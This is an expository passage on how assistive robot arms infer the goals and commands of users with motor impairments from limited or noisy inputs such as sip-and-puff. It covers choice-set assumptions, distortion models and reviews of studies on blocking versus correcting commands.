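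The robot also has to keep the user's limits out of her reward function. It could explain the missing "right" commands by giving "right" a low score, as though she disliked it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an example to distinguish a constraint, which rules an option out regardless of the rewards, from a penalty, whose effect depends on the rewards and on what the actions do. The distinction matters for an assistive arm because the limit applies to the user, not the robot. A robot that has learned to give "right" a low score will avoid moving right itself, even though she needs help with that movement.

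### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the robot stops assuming that the user can do everything, and tries to learn both her reward function and her choice set by watching her. Over hundreds of carries, she spills 75 percent of the coffee 78 percent of the time, and all of it the rest of the time. At least two explanations fit:

- She wants the cup upright, but can only spill 75 or 100 percent.
- She can carry the cup in all five ways, and wants exactly a quarter of the coffee left.

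Suppose the second explanation gives a 75 percent spill a score of 0, a 100 percent spill −0.25, and everything else −3. At β = 5, the two explanations predict the same behaviour to within about one part in a million, so in practice the robot can't tell which is right by watching longer. But it should keep the cup level if the first is right and pour most of the coffee away if the second is.

Economists call this an identification problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) explains that a choice reveals what a person prefers if they had the full set of options, but not if they had only one. Researchers often can't tell whether the person had every option, only one, or something in between.

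*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in car insurance, using households' choices of deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. More than three in four households made choices that made sense only if they had picked from a limited set of options. Low risk aversion could explain the data once the analysis allowed for limited sets, whereas some earlier studies had reported implausibly high levels.

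Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each choice set has some minimum size. In the coffee example, the robot's conclusion can depend on that minimum. Suppose the user always picks the best option she has. If the robot assumes that she had at least two of the five carries available, it can conclude from a 75 percent spill only that this carry isn't her least favourite, and both original hypotheses survive. If it assumes she had at least three, it has to reject "wants it upright", because at least one of her options would have spilled less. This user had fewer than three, so the robot is wrong to reject it.

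Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a broader result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. In particular, reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation hardly more complicated. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the robot needs some assumption that it cannot get from watching the person.

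*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar ambiguity in algorithms that estimate both what people want and what they expect their actions to do. Without further restrictions, such an algorithm cannot distinguish a truly valuable outcome from one the person is too optimistic about reaching.

The robot also can't wait for the user to show everything she can do, because she is trying to demonstrate the task well. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can tilt the cup or turn it over. At β = 5, the chance that she turns it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

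### What outside information can settle

A robot can avoid this mistake by observing the user during tasks whose goal it has been given. Suppose someone asks her to steer towards cup B, and she signals "forward" three times. A user who could signal "right" would do this only 2 percent of the time. If the robot started with even odds on whether she could signal "right", it now assigns a 98 percent probability that she cannot. When it hadn't been given the goal, it assigned a 95 percent probability to the wrong cup after the same three commands.

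Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied a related problem, in which users misunderstand what the controls do. Their software first learned how each user thought the controls worked from tasks with known goals, then used this to infer what the user wanted in new situations. They tested it with twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The learned model explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the software could use it to help them land. The researchers recommend training on several tasks, because with only one, the software could fit every command with a model in which the user expected it to lead straight to the goal.

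Even when a robot knows the user's goal, the user's abilities can remain unclear, since a user may leave out a movement because the task doesn't need it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, using two simulated robots that carry an object together. One robot has a hidden physical limit and the other has to compensate, so the second robot's movements also provide evidence of the limit. With this evidence, a third robot could take over as the limited robot's partner and do nearly as well as one that knew the true limits. But the hidden limit stayed fixed and came from a list of at most 2,665 candidates. A person's limits are harder to list, and they can change during the day as the person tires.

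A failed attempt can reveal both what a person wants and what they can't do. In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024) built a simulated world in which a helper has to infer both from watching a partner, such as a wheelchair user or someone too frail to lift furniture. If the partner tries to lift a sofa and fails, the helper learns that the partner wants to move it and can't. With an assistive arm, a failed attempt may not appear in the recorded commands, because a push too weak to register looks the same as no push. To distinguish them, the robot would need the raw joystick force or breath pressure.

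A robot can know part of a user's choice set without observing the user. The mode table of a sip-and-puff interface rules out diagonal movement for every user, but it doesn't show which of the remaining commands a particular person can produce, or for how long.

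## Can a robot tell a mistaken command from an intended one?

A mode table lists what a hard puff does, but not how often a particular user puffs softly when they mean to puff hard. The robot's designers can measure this in advance by prompting the user for puffs and recording what the interface registers. Gopinath and colleagues used this idea to build a method that works on one command at a time and needs no sensors beyond the interface.

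### From the wanted action to the measured puff

The model includes the action the user wants as well as the intended and measured commands. Suppose a user wants the robot to change mode and decides to give a hard puff, but the interface registers a soft one and the arm moves instead. The robot observes only the measured command, the soft puff.

The chain can break in two places. She may misremember the controls and choose the wrong command, or she may choose the right one and blow too gently. Gopinath and colleagues give each kind of error its own table of probabilities and combine the two with Bayes' theorem:

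P(a | m) ∝ P(a) · Σ P(m | i) · P(i | a)

Here a is the action the user wants, i is the command she intends and m is the command the interface measures. The sum runs over every command she might have intended, because the robot has to count all the ways in which a wanted action could have ended as this measured command. The three terms on the right are:

- P(a), the prior, which is how likely she is to want this action at this point in the task.
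- P(i | a), her understanding of the controls, which is how often she picks each command when she wants a given action.
- P(m | i), her distortion model, which is how often each command she intends registers as each of the possible commands.

### Measuring one person's errors

The experimenters collect data for the distortion model by showing prompts such as "Soft Puff" on a screen. The participant has five seconds to produce the command and gets no feedback. If 12 of her 20 hard puffs register as soft, the model assigns a 60 percent probability to that error.

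A separate test measured how well participants understood the controls. They saw a picture of a robot action and had five seconds to pick the command for it. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, explains that the test was timed because stress affects memory. Participants repeated the training and this test until they reached a minimum level of proficiency.

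It makes sense to test the two separately, because breath control is only part of what makes sip-and-puff difficult. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues restricted a joystick and a head array to the few commands that sip-and-puff offers. People then performed about equally on all three interfaces, and they did worse on the restricted joystick and head array than on the same devices with their usual controls. So some of the difficulty would remain even for a user with perfect breath control.

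Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 12 of 20 hard puffs register as soft, the true rate could plausibly lie between 36 and 81 percent. The rate can also change as the user tires or gets better with practice. Gopinath lists assuming fixed error rates as a limitation, and suggests updating the tables during use or also estimating fatigue and skill.

### What a soft puff can mean

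Suppose a user wants either to switch mode, which takes a hard puff, or to move the arm, which takes a soft puff. Assume for now that she never confuses the two controls. Suppose also that 60 percent of her intended hard puffs register as soft, while 95 percent of her intended soft puffs register correctly and the other 5 percent register as hard.

If the prior probability that she wants to switch mode is 30 percent, the probability that she wants to switch and the puff comes out soft is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The probability that she wants to move and the soft puff registers correctly is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. A soft puff can register in only these two ways, so when one does, the chance that she wanted to switch is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.665), or 21 percent. The table repeats this calculation for other priors and for a measured hard puff.

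| Prior for "switch mode" | After a measured soft puff | After a measured hard puff |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 77% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |
| 80% | 72% | 97% |
| 99% | 98% | over 99% |

This user's hard puffs are good evidence of what she intends, but her soft puffs are poor evidence. Once the prior for "switch mode" passes 61 percent, the robot calculates that a mode switch is more likely than a movement even after measuring a soft puff. At a prior of 99 percent, the strength of her puff has almost no effect on the result.

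Confusion about the controls weakens the evidence further. If she picks the wrong one of the two commands 10 percent of the time, a measured hard puff raises the probability that she wants to switch mode from 30 percent to 65 percent, instead of to 77 percent. The probability after a soft puff barely changes, because a soft puff was already poor evidence.

The distortion model can also improve the inference of goals. Suppose the robot is inferring whether the user wants a cup, which would need a mode switch next, or a bowl, which would not, and users pick the better command 73 percent of the time, as in the two-cup example. If the robot assumes that a measured soft puff was intended, it raises the probability of the bowl from 50 to 73 percent. With this user's distortion model, it raises the probability only to 55 percent, because many of her soft puffs are failed attempts at hard ones.

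To infer the user's goal, the robot should keep the measured puff and its uncertainty. If it "corrects" the soft puff to a hard one and passes on only the hard puff, the goal inference receives evidence for the cup, even though the measured puff slightly favoured the bowl. If the correction relied on the robot's own guess about the goal, the robot would then be counting that guess as new evidence for itself.

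### Blocking or replacing

When the robot infers a different command from the one it measured, Gopinath and colleagues let the measured command through if the inference is too uncertain. They measure uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If the entropy is low enough, the robot either blocks the measured command (filtered assistance) or replaces it with the inferred one (corrective assistance).

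If the prior for the user above is 80 percent and the threshold allows the robot to act, letting the command through after a measured soft puff gives her what she wants 28 percent of the time. Replacing the command does so 72 percent of the time. Blocking it never gives her what she wants straight away, but it avoids doing anything she doesn't want.

If a user wants to switch modes, a robot that blocks soft puffs makes her keep trying until a hard puff registers, which takes 2.5 attempts on average. If the robot instead replaces soft puffs with hard ones, her first attempt works whether it registers as soft or hard.

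If she wanted to move the arm, replacing her command is worse than blocking it. With replacement, every puff, hard or soft, switches the mode, and she has to switch back before she can try again. Blocking also stops her from moving the arm, but leaves it in the mode she wanted.

People who feel misunderstood tend to repeat themselves, but the formula evaluates each command separately, so it ignores the repetition. If the robot combined successive puffs and treated her slips as independent, three soft puffs in a row would lower the probability of "switch mode" from the prior of 80 percent to 50, and a fourth would lower it to 39. A tired user's slips probably aren't independent, so the robot should revise its interpretation somewhat more slowly than that, but it should still revise it eventually.

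### Ten people and a simulated robot

Gopinath and colleagues compared blocking, replacing and no help in a study with ten people. Neither their paper nor Gopinath's dissertation reports whether any participant had a motor impairment, so the results may not apply to the people the method is meant for.

Participants used sip-and-puff to steer a simulated point robot along a set path on a screen. The robot could move in two directions and rotate, with one mode for each. Each participant did 36 trials, 12 per condition, for a total of 360. A trial failed if the robot wasn't in the right place and orientation within 50 seconds.

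Replacement worked best. Participants finished fastest with it, almost all completed every trial, and they reported a significantly lower workload. They also strongly preferred it.

Blocking was slower than no help, and each pair of conditions differed significantly in time (p < 0.01). Gopinath and colleagues suggest that this happened because the three modes ran in a circle, so two switches the wrong way led to the same mode as one switch the right way. Without help, a participant who went the wrong way could keep going. With blocking, the robot stopped every switch in that direction, and the participant made no progress until they worked out which command it would accept. Even so, participants rated blocking as easier and more efficient than no help.

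Every successful trial with either form of help took exactly five mode switches, the minimum possible, while successful trials without help took up to three times as many. Reaching the minimum with help is unsurprising, because the robot stopped or replaced switches that weren't on the shortest route.

The robot knew the route, and at each moment only one command was best, so it could treat any other command as a mistake. That makes the study a good test of whether correction helps when the robot already knows the plan. But participants had no reason to change their plans, so the study doesn't test well whether the robot can tell a slip from a change of plan.

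Some participants noticed that the robot replaced wrong commands with the right ones, and took advantage of this. Gopinath worries that users who do this could lose their skill at steering, and suggests temporarily switching off the correction when the robot detects this behavior. Gopinath and colleagues consider blocking useful in training, because it forces the user to find the right command, and replacement useful when speed matters, such as when crossing a road in a powered wheelchair.

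In the simulations in Gopinath's dissertation, randomly chosen commands were harder for the robot to handle than noisy signals. When simulated users picked their intended command at random 10 percent of the time, the robot inferred the right command in 93 to 100 percent of cases, even if their signals were very noisy. When they picked at random 70 percent of the time, accuracy fell to between 36 and 74 percent. The robot then never intervened, because its uncertainty was always above the threshold for doing so. This kept it from acting on unreliable guesses, but it also meant that the users who most often confused the controls got no help.

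### On a real arm

At home, nobody gives the robot the user's route in advance. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues therefore designed a version that doesn't need to know the task. It uses safety to decide which commands to question:

1. The robot predicts where its hand would end up if it carried out the measured command.
2. If the hand wouldn't hit a known object, the robot carries out the command unchanged.
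3. If the hand would hit something, the robot rules out that action and starts by treating the others as equally likely.
4. It then adjusts for timing. A repeat of the previous action becomes more likely if the user gave it very recently or if it was a movement, and less likely after a long pause.
5. It uses the user's two personal tables to infer the command she meant. If it is confident enough, it replaces the measured command, and otherwise it blocks it.

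This version no longer corrects harmless slips. If a hard puff registers as soft and the arm drifts into empty space, the robot does not intervene. The robot also requires little certainty to replace a command. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that all actions are equally likely. With four possible actions, the robot can replace a command when the most likely action has a probability of only 50 percent and the other three are equally likely.

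The woman and man with spinal cord injuries whose unassisted runs with the cup were described earlier also did the task with this help. Each entry below gives results from their two runs, except workload, which is a single questionnaire score out of 100.

| | Woman, no help | Woman, with help | Man, no help | Man, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
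| Collisions | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Mode switches | 34, 49 | 33, 61 | 135, 126 | 171, 206 |
| Time (seconds) | 119, 167 | 124, 149 | 455, 528 | 350, 351 |
| Workload | 52.3 | 49.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

Collisions fell to zero for both people. But a robot that stopped before hitting anything, without inferring what the user meant, should also avoid collisions. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues compared their system only with unassisted control, so the collision figures can't show what the inference added.

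The man's times are better evidence for it. His runs were 29 percent shorter on average, which Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attribute to the robot correcting his mode switches quickly. A robot that only stopped, instead of correcting the mode, would probably have slowed him down, as blocking slowed participants in the simulated task. But he did only two runs per condition, so practice or luck could also explain much of the difference.

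Mode switches rose by an average of 44 percent for the man and 13 percent for the woman. Some of these may be switches the robot made correctly on the user's behalf, and others may be wrong guesses the user had to undo. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues can't tell which are which from the measures they recorded. To find out, they could have replayed the corrections to the participants and asked what they had meant each time.

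Both participants found the robot obstructive. It blocked commands whenever its safety check failed, and they didn't fully understand why. To the user, a blocked command looks the same as a puff that didn't register, so she may blow harder, which is a different command.

The personal tables were also less reliable than in the simulated study. The woman found the test of how well participants understood the controls confusing, and her tables were noisy. Participants had to name the command for a robot action, which is unlike steering an arm towards a shelf. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues recommend collecting the data in conditions closer to real use.

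*Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* (Loke and Argall, 2025) replaces the tables with a recurrent neural network, which reads a signal step by step and keeps a running summary of what came before. Timing could help because breath pressure passes through the soft range on its way to a hard puff, so the first instant of a hard puff can look soft. The network infers the intended command directly and doesn't depend on the robot, the task or the surroundings, so a user's model can be moved from one robot arm to another.

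Loke and Argall tested two forms of assistance based on the network with people with spinal cord injuries, who used sip-and-puff to steer a seven-jointed arm. The assistance reduced collisions, and participants found steering easier and more intuitive with it. This is encouraging, because participants in the two case studies had complained that the robot got in their way. *Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation* (October 2025) also evaluates this kind of assistance through case studies with people with spinal cord injuries.

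### When the user is wrong about the robot

Even without a problem of breath or memory, a user may give a poor command because they misunderstand how the system moves. Reddy and colleagues explained poor commands this way in their Lunar Lander study. Their software replaces the user's command with one that produces the movement the user expected.

Suppose a user believes that the arm is in height mode when it is in a sideways mode. She gives a soft puff to raise the arm, and it moves sideways. She was wrong only about the mode, since the interface registered the puff she intended and a soft puff would have raised the arm in height mode. She needs the arm to go up, or a clearer display of the current mode.

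Gopinath and colleagues object that this approach attributes every poor command to a false belief, so it can't account for a user who knows what to do but can't do it reliably. Their own model, however, can't represent a user's false beliefs about how far the arm will travel or how quickly it will stop, because its table for the controls covers only which command goes with which action.

The two explanations predict different patterns of error. Suppose the robot registers three soft puffs in a row when the task calls for a mode switch. The chance of this is 22 percent if the user from the earlier example is trying to give a hard puff each time, and 86 percent if she wrongly believes that a soft puff is the right command. Starting from even odds, the robot should therefore put the probability of a false belief at 80 percent after three soft puffs, but at only 61 percent after one. A robot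 that has to respond to the first puff can't do much better than guess.

Prompted tests also help here. If a user can puff hard reliably on request but not while steering, poor breath control probably isn't the cause, although the test may not reproduce the fatigue and stress of a real task. One person can also have both problems. Someone new to the arm probably misjudges how it moves and also struggles with the straw, and the misjudgements should fade sooner than the limits of her breath.

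### When the user means to make contact

Nejati Javaremi and colleagues assume that any unsafe command is unintended. This was reasonable in their cup task, since participants had little reason to hit the shelf on purpose. But people also use robots for tasks that require contact with the body. *Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults* describes a man called Henry who uses a head tracker to steer a mobile robot for tasks that include feeding himself and scratching itches.

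A rule like this one would treat every attempt to scratch an itch on the user's face as a slip if the robot's map lists the face as an obstacle, and it wouldn't protect the user's face from real slips if the map leaves it out. A user might also want to push a cup aside with the back of the robot's hand, or brace the arm against a table.

If a robot assigns an action a prior probability of zero, Bayes' theorem keeps that probability at zero however often and clearly the user asks for the action. Even a prior of 1 percent would let a persistent user eventually get the robot to act, provided it combined the evidence from her repeated commands.

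A robot can protect the user without assuming that her command was a mistake. Suppose an accidental collision would do 10 units of harm and a deliberate contact would bring 1 unit of benefit. The robot should go ahead only if the probability that she intended the contact is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If it estimates 80 percent, it should still stop, but it should record that estimate and perhaps ask her to confirm. The system that Nejati Javaremi and colleagues built replaces the command with another action, and software that later learned from those replacements would have no evidence that she had wanted contact.

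### Wishes that never become commands

All of these methods start from a command that the user tried to give. They can still work in some cases where the user is completely unable to produce that command. Suppose a user can no longer produce a hard puff but still tries, and every attempt registers as soft. Her distortion model then records that 100 percent of her hard puffs come out soft. If the prior probability of a mode switch is 80 percent, a measured soft puff means "switch mode" with a probability of 81 percent, and the robot can switch for her.

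After a few weeks of failed attempts, she may stop trying to puff hard. She then intends the soft puffs she makes, so the robot has no mistake to correct. The same applies to the user who wants cup B, on the right, but can't push a joystick sideways. If she has learned to push only forwards, a perfect distortion model correctly infers that she meant "forward" all three times, and the robot still assigns a 95 percent probability to her wanting cup A.

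The table for the controls could in principle record her workaround. If a test showed that she pushes forward even when asked to move the arm right, "forward" would stop counting against cup B. The robot's belief would return to 50 percent, which is an improvement, but the robot would still have no evidence of which cup she wants.

Sometimes the interface has no command for the movement the user wants, such as the diagonal in the corner example from Barsoum and colleagues. The arm may then follow a path she would not have chosen, even if every puff registers as she meant it.

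## What can a robot learn when the user cannot demonstrate what they want?

A robot can learn from a user's best effort even when she can't demonstrate what she wants, provided it compares that effort with the right alternatives. For example, a user who tries to carry a cup of coffee level but spills 75 percent of it may seem careless compared with someone who spills none, but she seems careful compared with someone who turns the cup over. Jonnavittula and Losey propose comparing each demonstration only with motions that are similar to it or simpler to produce, because the user could plausibly have made those instead.

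The robot has to guess these alternatives and will get some wrong, so Jonnavittula and Losey prefer to underestimate what the user can do.

### The case for underestimating

The proofs assume a simplified user who always picks the best option she has, so β is infinite. They also assume that no two motions score exactly the same and that the robot's choice set contains the motion she showed, which the robot can easily ensure by adding the motion after seeing it.

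Under these assumptions, a demonstration rules out any reward function that gives a higher score to another motion in the assumed choice set, and it fits every other reward function.

Suppose the robot considers three goals the user might have: keeping the cup upright, spilling all the coffee, or leaving exactly a quarter of it in the cup. The user wants to keep the cup upright, but her best attempt spills 75 percent of the coffee.

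| Carries the robot assumes she could have made | Wishes that fit a 75% spill |
|---|---|
| Spilling 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | Leave a quarter |
| Spilling 75 or 100% (the truth) | Keep it upright; leave a quarter |
| Spilling 75% only | Keep it upright; leave a quarter; spill everything |

The first and last rows show the two worst cases mentioned earlier, in which the robot becomes certain of the wrong wish or learns nothing. The user's choice is the best of everything she can do, so it is also the best of any smaller set that contains it. The robot therefore never rules out her true reward function by leaving out some of her other options, but it can do so by including options she doesn't have.

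Jonnavittula and Losey also prove that a robot that overestimates the user's choice set ends up at least as confident as one that knows the true set, and that a robot that underestimates it ends up at most as confident. They measure confidence by the entropy of the robot's belief, and they call the first robot risk-seeking and the second risk-averse. The result seems also to require that the hypotheses start out about equally likely. If a demonstration rules out a hypothesis that had a 98 percent probability and leaves two that had 1 percent each, the robot has fewer hypotheses but is less certain than before.

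### Why the robot can't wait for the user to show her limits

As explained earlier, a user who is trying to demonstrate the task well rarely shows her worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey put an upper bound on the probability that she shows her worst option at least once in N demonstrations:

P ≤ 1 − [(K − 2 + exp(β)) / (K − 1 + exp(β))]^N

Here K is the number of motions she can choose from, and the rewards run from 0 for the worst motion to 1 for the best. For a user who can only tilt the cup or turn it over, K is 2. At β = 5, she turns it over in at most 0.67 percent of demonstrations, which gives the earlier bound of 29 percent for 50 demonstrations. Reaching 95 percent would take at least 447 demonstrations.

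The robot learns a user's limits sooner when she demonstrates less reliably. At β = 1, ten demonstrations would give it a 96 percent chance of seeing the cup turned over. It would therefore take longest to learn the limits of the people who demonstrate most carefully.

### Generating similar and simpler motions

Instead of waiting, the robot can generate alternatives from the demonstrations it has. Jonnavittula and Losey use three kinds.

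For the noisy kind, the robot deforms the recorded motion at random, as though the user had pressed the joystick slightly the wrong way:

ξ′ = ξ + A · σ

Here ξ is the demonstrated motion, σ is random noise and A sets the shape of the deformation.

For the sparser kind, the robot looks for a similar motion that takes less input. Every correction costs the user effort, so she could presumably have left some out:

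U* = arg min ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · ‖U‖₁²

U is a sequence of joystick inputs, g(U) is the motion those inputs would produce, and ‖U‖₁ is the total size of the inputs. The first term penalises motions that differ from the demonstration, the second penalises input, and λ sets the balance between them. The alternative motion is g(U*).

For the steadier kind, the robot penalises changes of input instead, because holding a joystick still is usually easier than switching between moving the cup and levelling it:

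U* = arg min ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · Σ ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖²

Here u_t is the input at time t. The robot adds all these alternatives to the demonstrations and uses the combined set as the choice set in the Boltzmann model, again with a finite β.

The result depends on λ. Suppose the user's inputs total 6 units, of which 2 are corrections that stop the cup turning over. Leaving out the corrections adds 4 to the first term of the sparser formula, and leaving out all input adds 100. For λ below 0.2, the original demonstration is the best of these three options, so the robot gains no alternative. Between 0.2 and 6, the motion with the cup turned over is best. Above 6, the best option is an arm that never moves and spills nothing, which makes the user look careless again unless the reward function also values moving the cup. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that their method needs tuning and that the right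 settings may depend on the environment.

The choice of alternatives matters just as much. This table uses the two original hypotheses, "upright" and "spill", with β = 5 and one demonstration that spills 75 percent.

| Alternatives the robot generates | Belief that she wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One spilling 65%, one spilling 85% | 50% |
| One spilling 65%, one 85%, one 100% | 66% |
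| One spilling 100% | 78% |
| One spilling 100%, one spilling nothing | 9% |

The robot learns nothing from small random deformations here because they reduce the spill as often as they increase it. If the user had carried the cup nearly level, most deformations would have made the carry worse, so they would have been more informative. The simpler motions are useful because they tend to be worse than the demonstration at what the user was working on.

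### Four simulations and ten students

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated users with different values of β, in four tasks:

| Task | Limit on the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Steer a point to a goal while avoiding lava | Sees only a short distance |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Cannot change input often |
| Land a spacecraft on the moon | Cannot change input often |
| Drive three cars through an obstacle course | Controls one car at a time |

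The researchers compared this method with a robot that knew the true choice set and with two baselines. The baselines were standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the user can give any demonstration, and a method that used only noisy alternatives. With similar and simpler alternatives, the robot could use the users' poor demonstrations to work out what they wanted. The standard method was overconfident and both methods with small choice sets were overcautious, which is consistent with the proofs. In each task the robot chose from a short list of reward functions that the researchers had written by hand, which makes the problem easier than it would be in someone's home.

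They then ran a study with ten students from Virginia Tech, who used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-jointed arm. Jonnavittula and Losey do not report that any of them had a motor impairment. The researchers built a different limit into each of three tasks:

- Participants had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around the obstacle, but they could control only the position of its hand.
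- They had to stack a marker precisely while the software added noise to the arm's motion.
- They had to carry coffee upright, but moving the cup across the table also tilted it.

Each participant gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot learned a reward function r(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ lists measurable features of the motion ξ and θ gives each feature a weight. The researchers measured error, the distance between the true weights and the inferred ones. They also measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's chosen motion scored than the best possible motion under the true weights.

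Standard Bayesian learning reproduced the flawed demonstrations, and noisy alternatives alone weren't enough to reveal what participants meant. The full method had the lowest error and regret, and its motions were close to the best possible. Participants rated it higher than both baselines on whether it had learned their objective and whether they would use it again (p < 0.01).

The study shows that the method can infer what someone wants when the controls prevent them from demonstrating it, but not how often it wrongly infers that they want something the controls prevent. Every participant was trying to do something better than the controls allowed, so a robot that always assumed this would have done well. The limits were also built into the controls and were the same for everyone, whereas an impairment can affect which inputs are easy for a person.

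### How the alternatives can mislead

The formula for noisy alternatives changes the motion directly, without checking which inputs could have produced it. For a sip-and-puff user, it can generate a diagonal movement that no sequence of sips and puffs would produce. A "simpler" motion can also require steadier input than the user can give. Someone who can hold a head switch for only two seconds can't make a motion that needs one long press, and may find many short taps easier.

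A single unreachable alternative can reverse the robot's conclusion, as the last row of the table for the coffee example shows. Freedman and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid world. Their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean "end". The robot assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra option led the robot to infer badly wrong rewards, with a regret of 0.67.

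The method can also draw the wrong conclusion about a user who wanted the cup tilted. Suppose an able user deliberately pours out three quarters of the coffee. Her demonstration is the same as that of the user who was doing her best. If the robot generates only the overturned cup as an alternative, it again assigns a 78 percent probability to her wanting the cup upright. After five such demonstrations, the probability rises to 99.8 percent.

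Adding "leave a quarter" to the hypotheses would give the robot an explanation that fits her. But a reward function with a single weight on tilt can only favour more tilt or less, so it can't represent a wish for a particular angle. Even with the extra hypothesis, these demonstrations alone wouldn't be enough for the robot to tell the two users apart.

Users who make random errors cause a further problem, because the proofs don't cover them. Suppose a user wants to keep the cup upright but can only carry it in ways that spill 50, 75 or 100 percent. At β = 5, she spills 75 percent in about a fifth of her demonstrations. If the robot sees one of these and compares it only with a 50 percent spill, it becomes 78 percent sure that she wants to spill. It makes this mistake even though it underestimates her ability, considering only two of the three carries she can make. A perfectly reliable user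 would never have produced that demonstration. More demonstrations should usually correct the mistake, but many users can't spare the effort.

### A small choice set or a large one?

Freedman and colleagues, who prefer large choice sets, also report results on confidence that conflict with the proofs. Compared with a robot that knew the true set, the robot tended to be less confident when its set contained all the person's options and some extra ones, and it was more confident when its set was too small but contained the best option.

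Noise probably explains much of this difference. Freedman and colleagues' simulated person always picked the best option, but the robot interpreted the choice with the Boltzmann model, which allows for errors. Suppose a user can spill nothing or everything, and spills nothing. At β = 1, the robot becomes 73 percent sure that she wants the cup upright. If it wrongly assumes that she could also have spilled 10 percent, its confidence falls to 68 percent, because a user who wanted the cup upright might easily have chosen that instead. For a perfectly reliable user, the extra option would make no difference. Yet in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations, which included noisy users, overestimating the user's options produced overconfidence. The effect probably depends on which options the robot wrongly adds.

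For someone with a motor impairment, what the robot eventually does matters more than its confidence. Freedman and colleagues' average regrets suggest how the two pieces of advice fit together:

| Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Some of the person's options, including her best, and nothing else | 0.04 |
| All her options, plus a better one she lacks | 0.23 |
| Some of her options, plus a better one she lacks | 2.06 |

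Jonnavittula and Losey's method belongs in the first row if the user can perform every alternative it generates. A robot that assumes she can do everything belongs in the second. But the method falls into the third row if it generates even one motion that she cannot perform and that is better than the best one she can, because it also leaves out many things she can do. So a small set of alternatives is a good choice only if the robot can check that she can perform everything in it.

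Each row averages over 24 randomly chosen pairs of choice sets, and the results vary widely, so the 0.04 could easily be zero. The evidence that large sets help is equally weak. The mean regret of −0.04 mentioned earlier is just the first row with its sign reversed, because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one case into the other.

Small sets have an advantage that the averages don't capture. If the user makes a motion outside the robot's set, the robot can immediately detect that the set was wrong, whereas no demonstration will ever contradict a set that is too large. After detecting such an error, Jonnavittula and Losey's robot adds the motion to its set and continues, while Freedman and colleagues suggest falling back on some safe behaviour.

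### Estimating ability and reward together

The robot could also infer the user's ability. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) describes an early version of this idea, in which the robot considers combinations of a reward function and an expertise level and updates its belief in each as it watches demonstrations. In simulations, inferring both gave errors about a hundredth the size of those from wrong assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise.

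However, expertise here means how reliably someone picks the better option, which β already measures. As in the coffee example, the robot can conclude that a person often chooses badly, but it can't represent a person who chooses well from a short list.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) adds a personal bias. Demonstrator i acts on the reward weights θ + ε_i, where everyone shares θ and ε_i is that person's deviation from it. Each person also has their own β. The method estimates all of these together and gives people with a higher β more influence on θ.

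If one person always tilts the cup and several others keep it level, the method can attribute the tilt to that person's bias. It can't do this with a single user, because her behaviour depends only on the sum θ + ε_i, so any split between the two terms fits equally well. Adding more sip-and-puff users wouldn't help if the interface makes them all tilt the cup, since the method could then attribute the tilt to θ. Pooling people also assumes that they want the same thing, which is a poor assumption for a robot meant to learn one person's preferences.

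Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let reliability differ between aspects of a task. A person might carefully keep a cup upright while paying no attention to its distance from a laptop. Their model is:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · θ_i · Φ_i(ξ))

Here β_i is how reliably the person controls feature i, and θ_i is how much they care about it. If β_i is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about θ_i, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature or has a preference they can't demonstrate.

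To find such features, the robot measures how much each one varies between demonstrations, because a feature that someone controls carefully should vary little. It compares the variation with simulated examples, then tells the user which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with twelve people and a real arm, naming the feature raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while asking for more demonstrations without naming it lowered the quality by 0.018. The difference was statistically significant but small. The robot also always named the right feature in the study, which it might not do in practice.

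This works well for someone whose attention was elsewhere, but variation can mislead the robot when the user has a fixed physical limit. A user who spills 75 percent every time shows no variation, so the robot would probably conclude that she was controlling the spill carefully and wouldn't ask about it. If it did ask, another demonstration would have the same flaw, but the question might still be useful if she could answer it another way.

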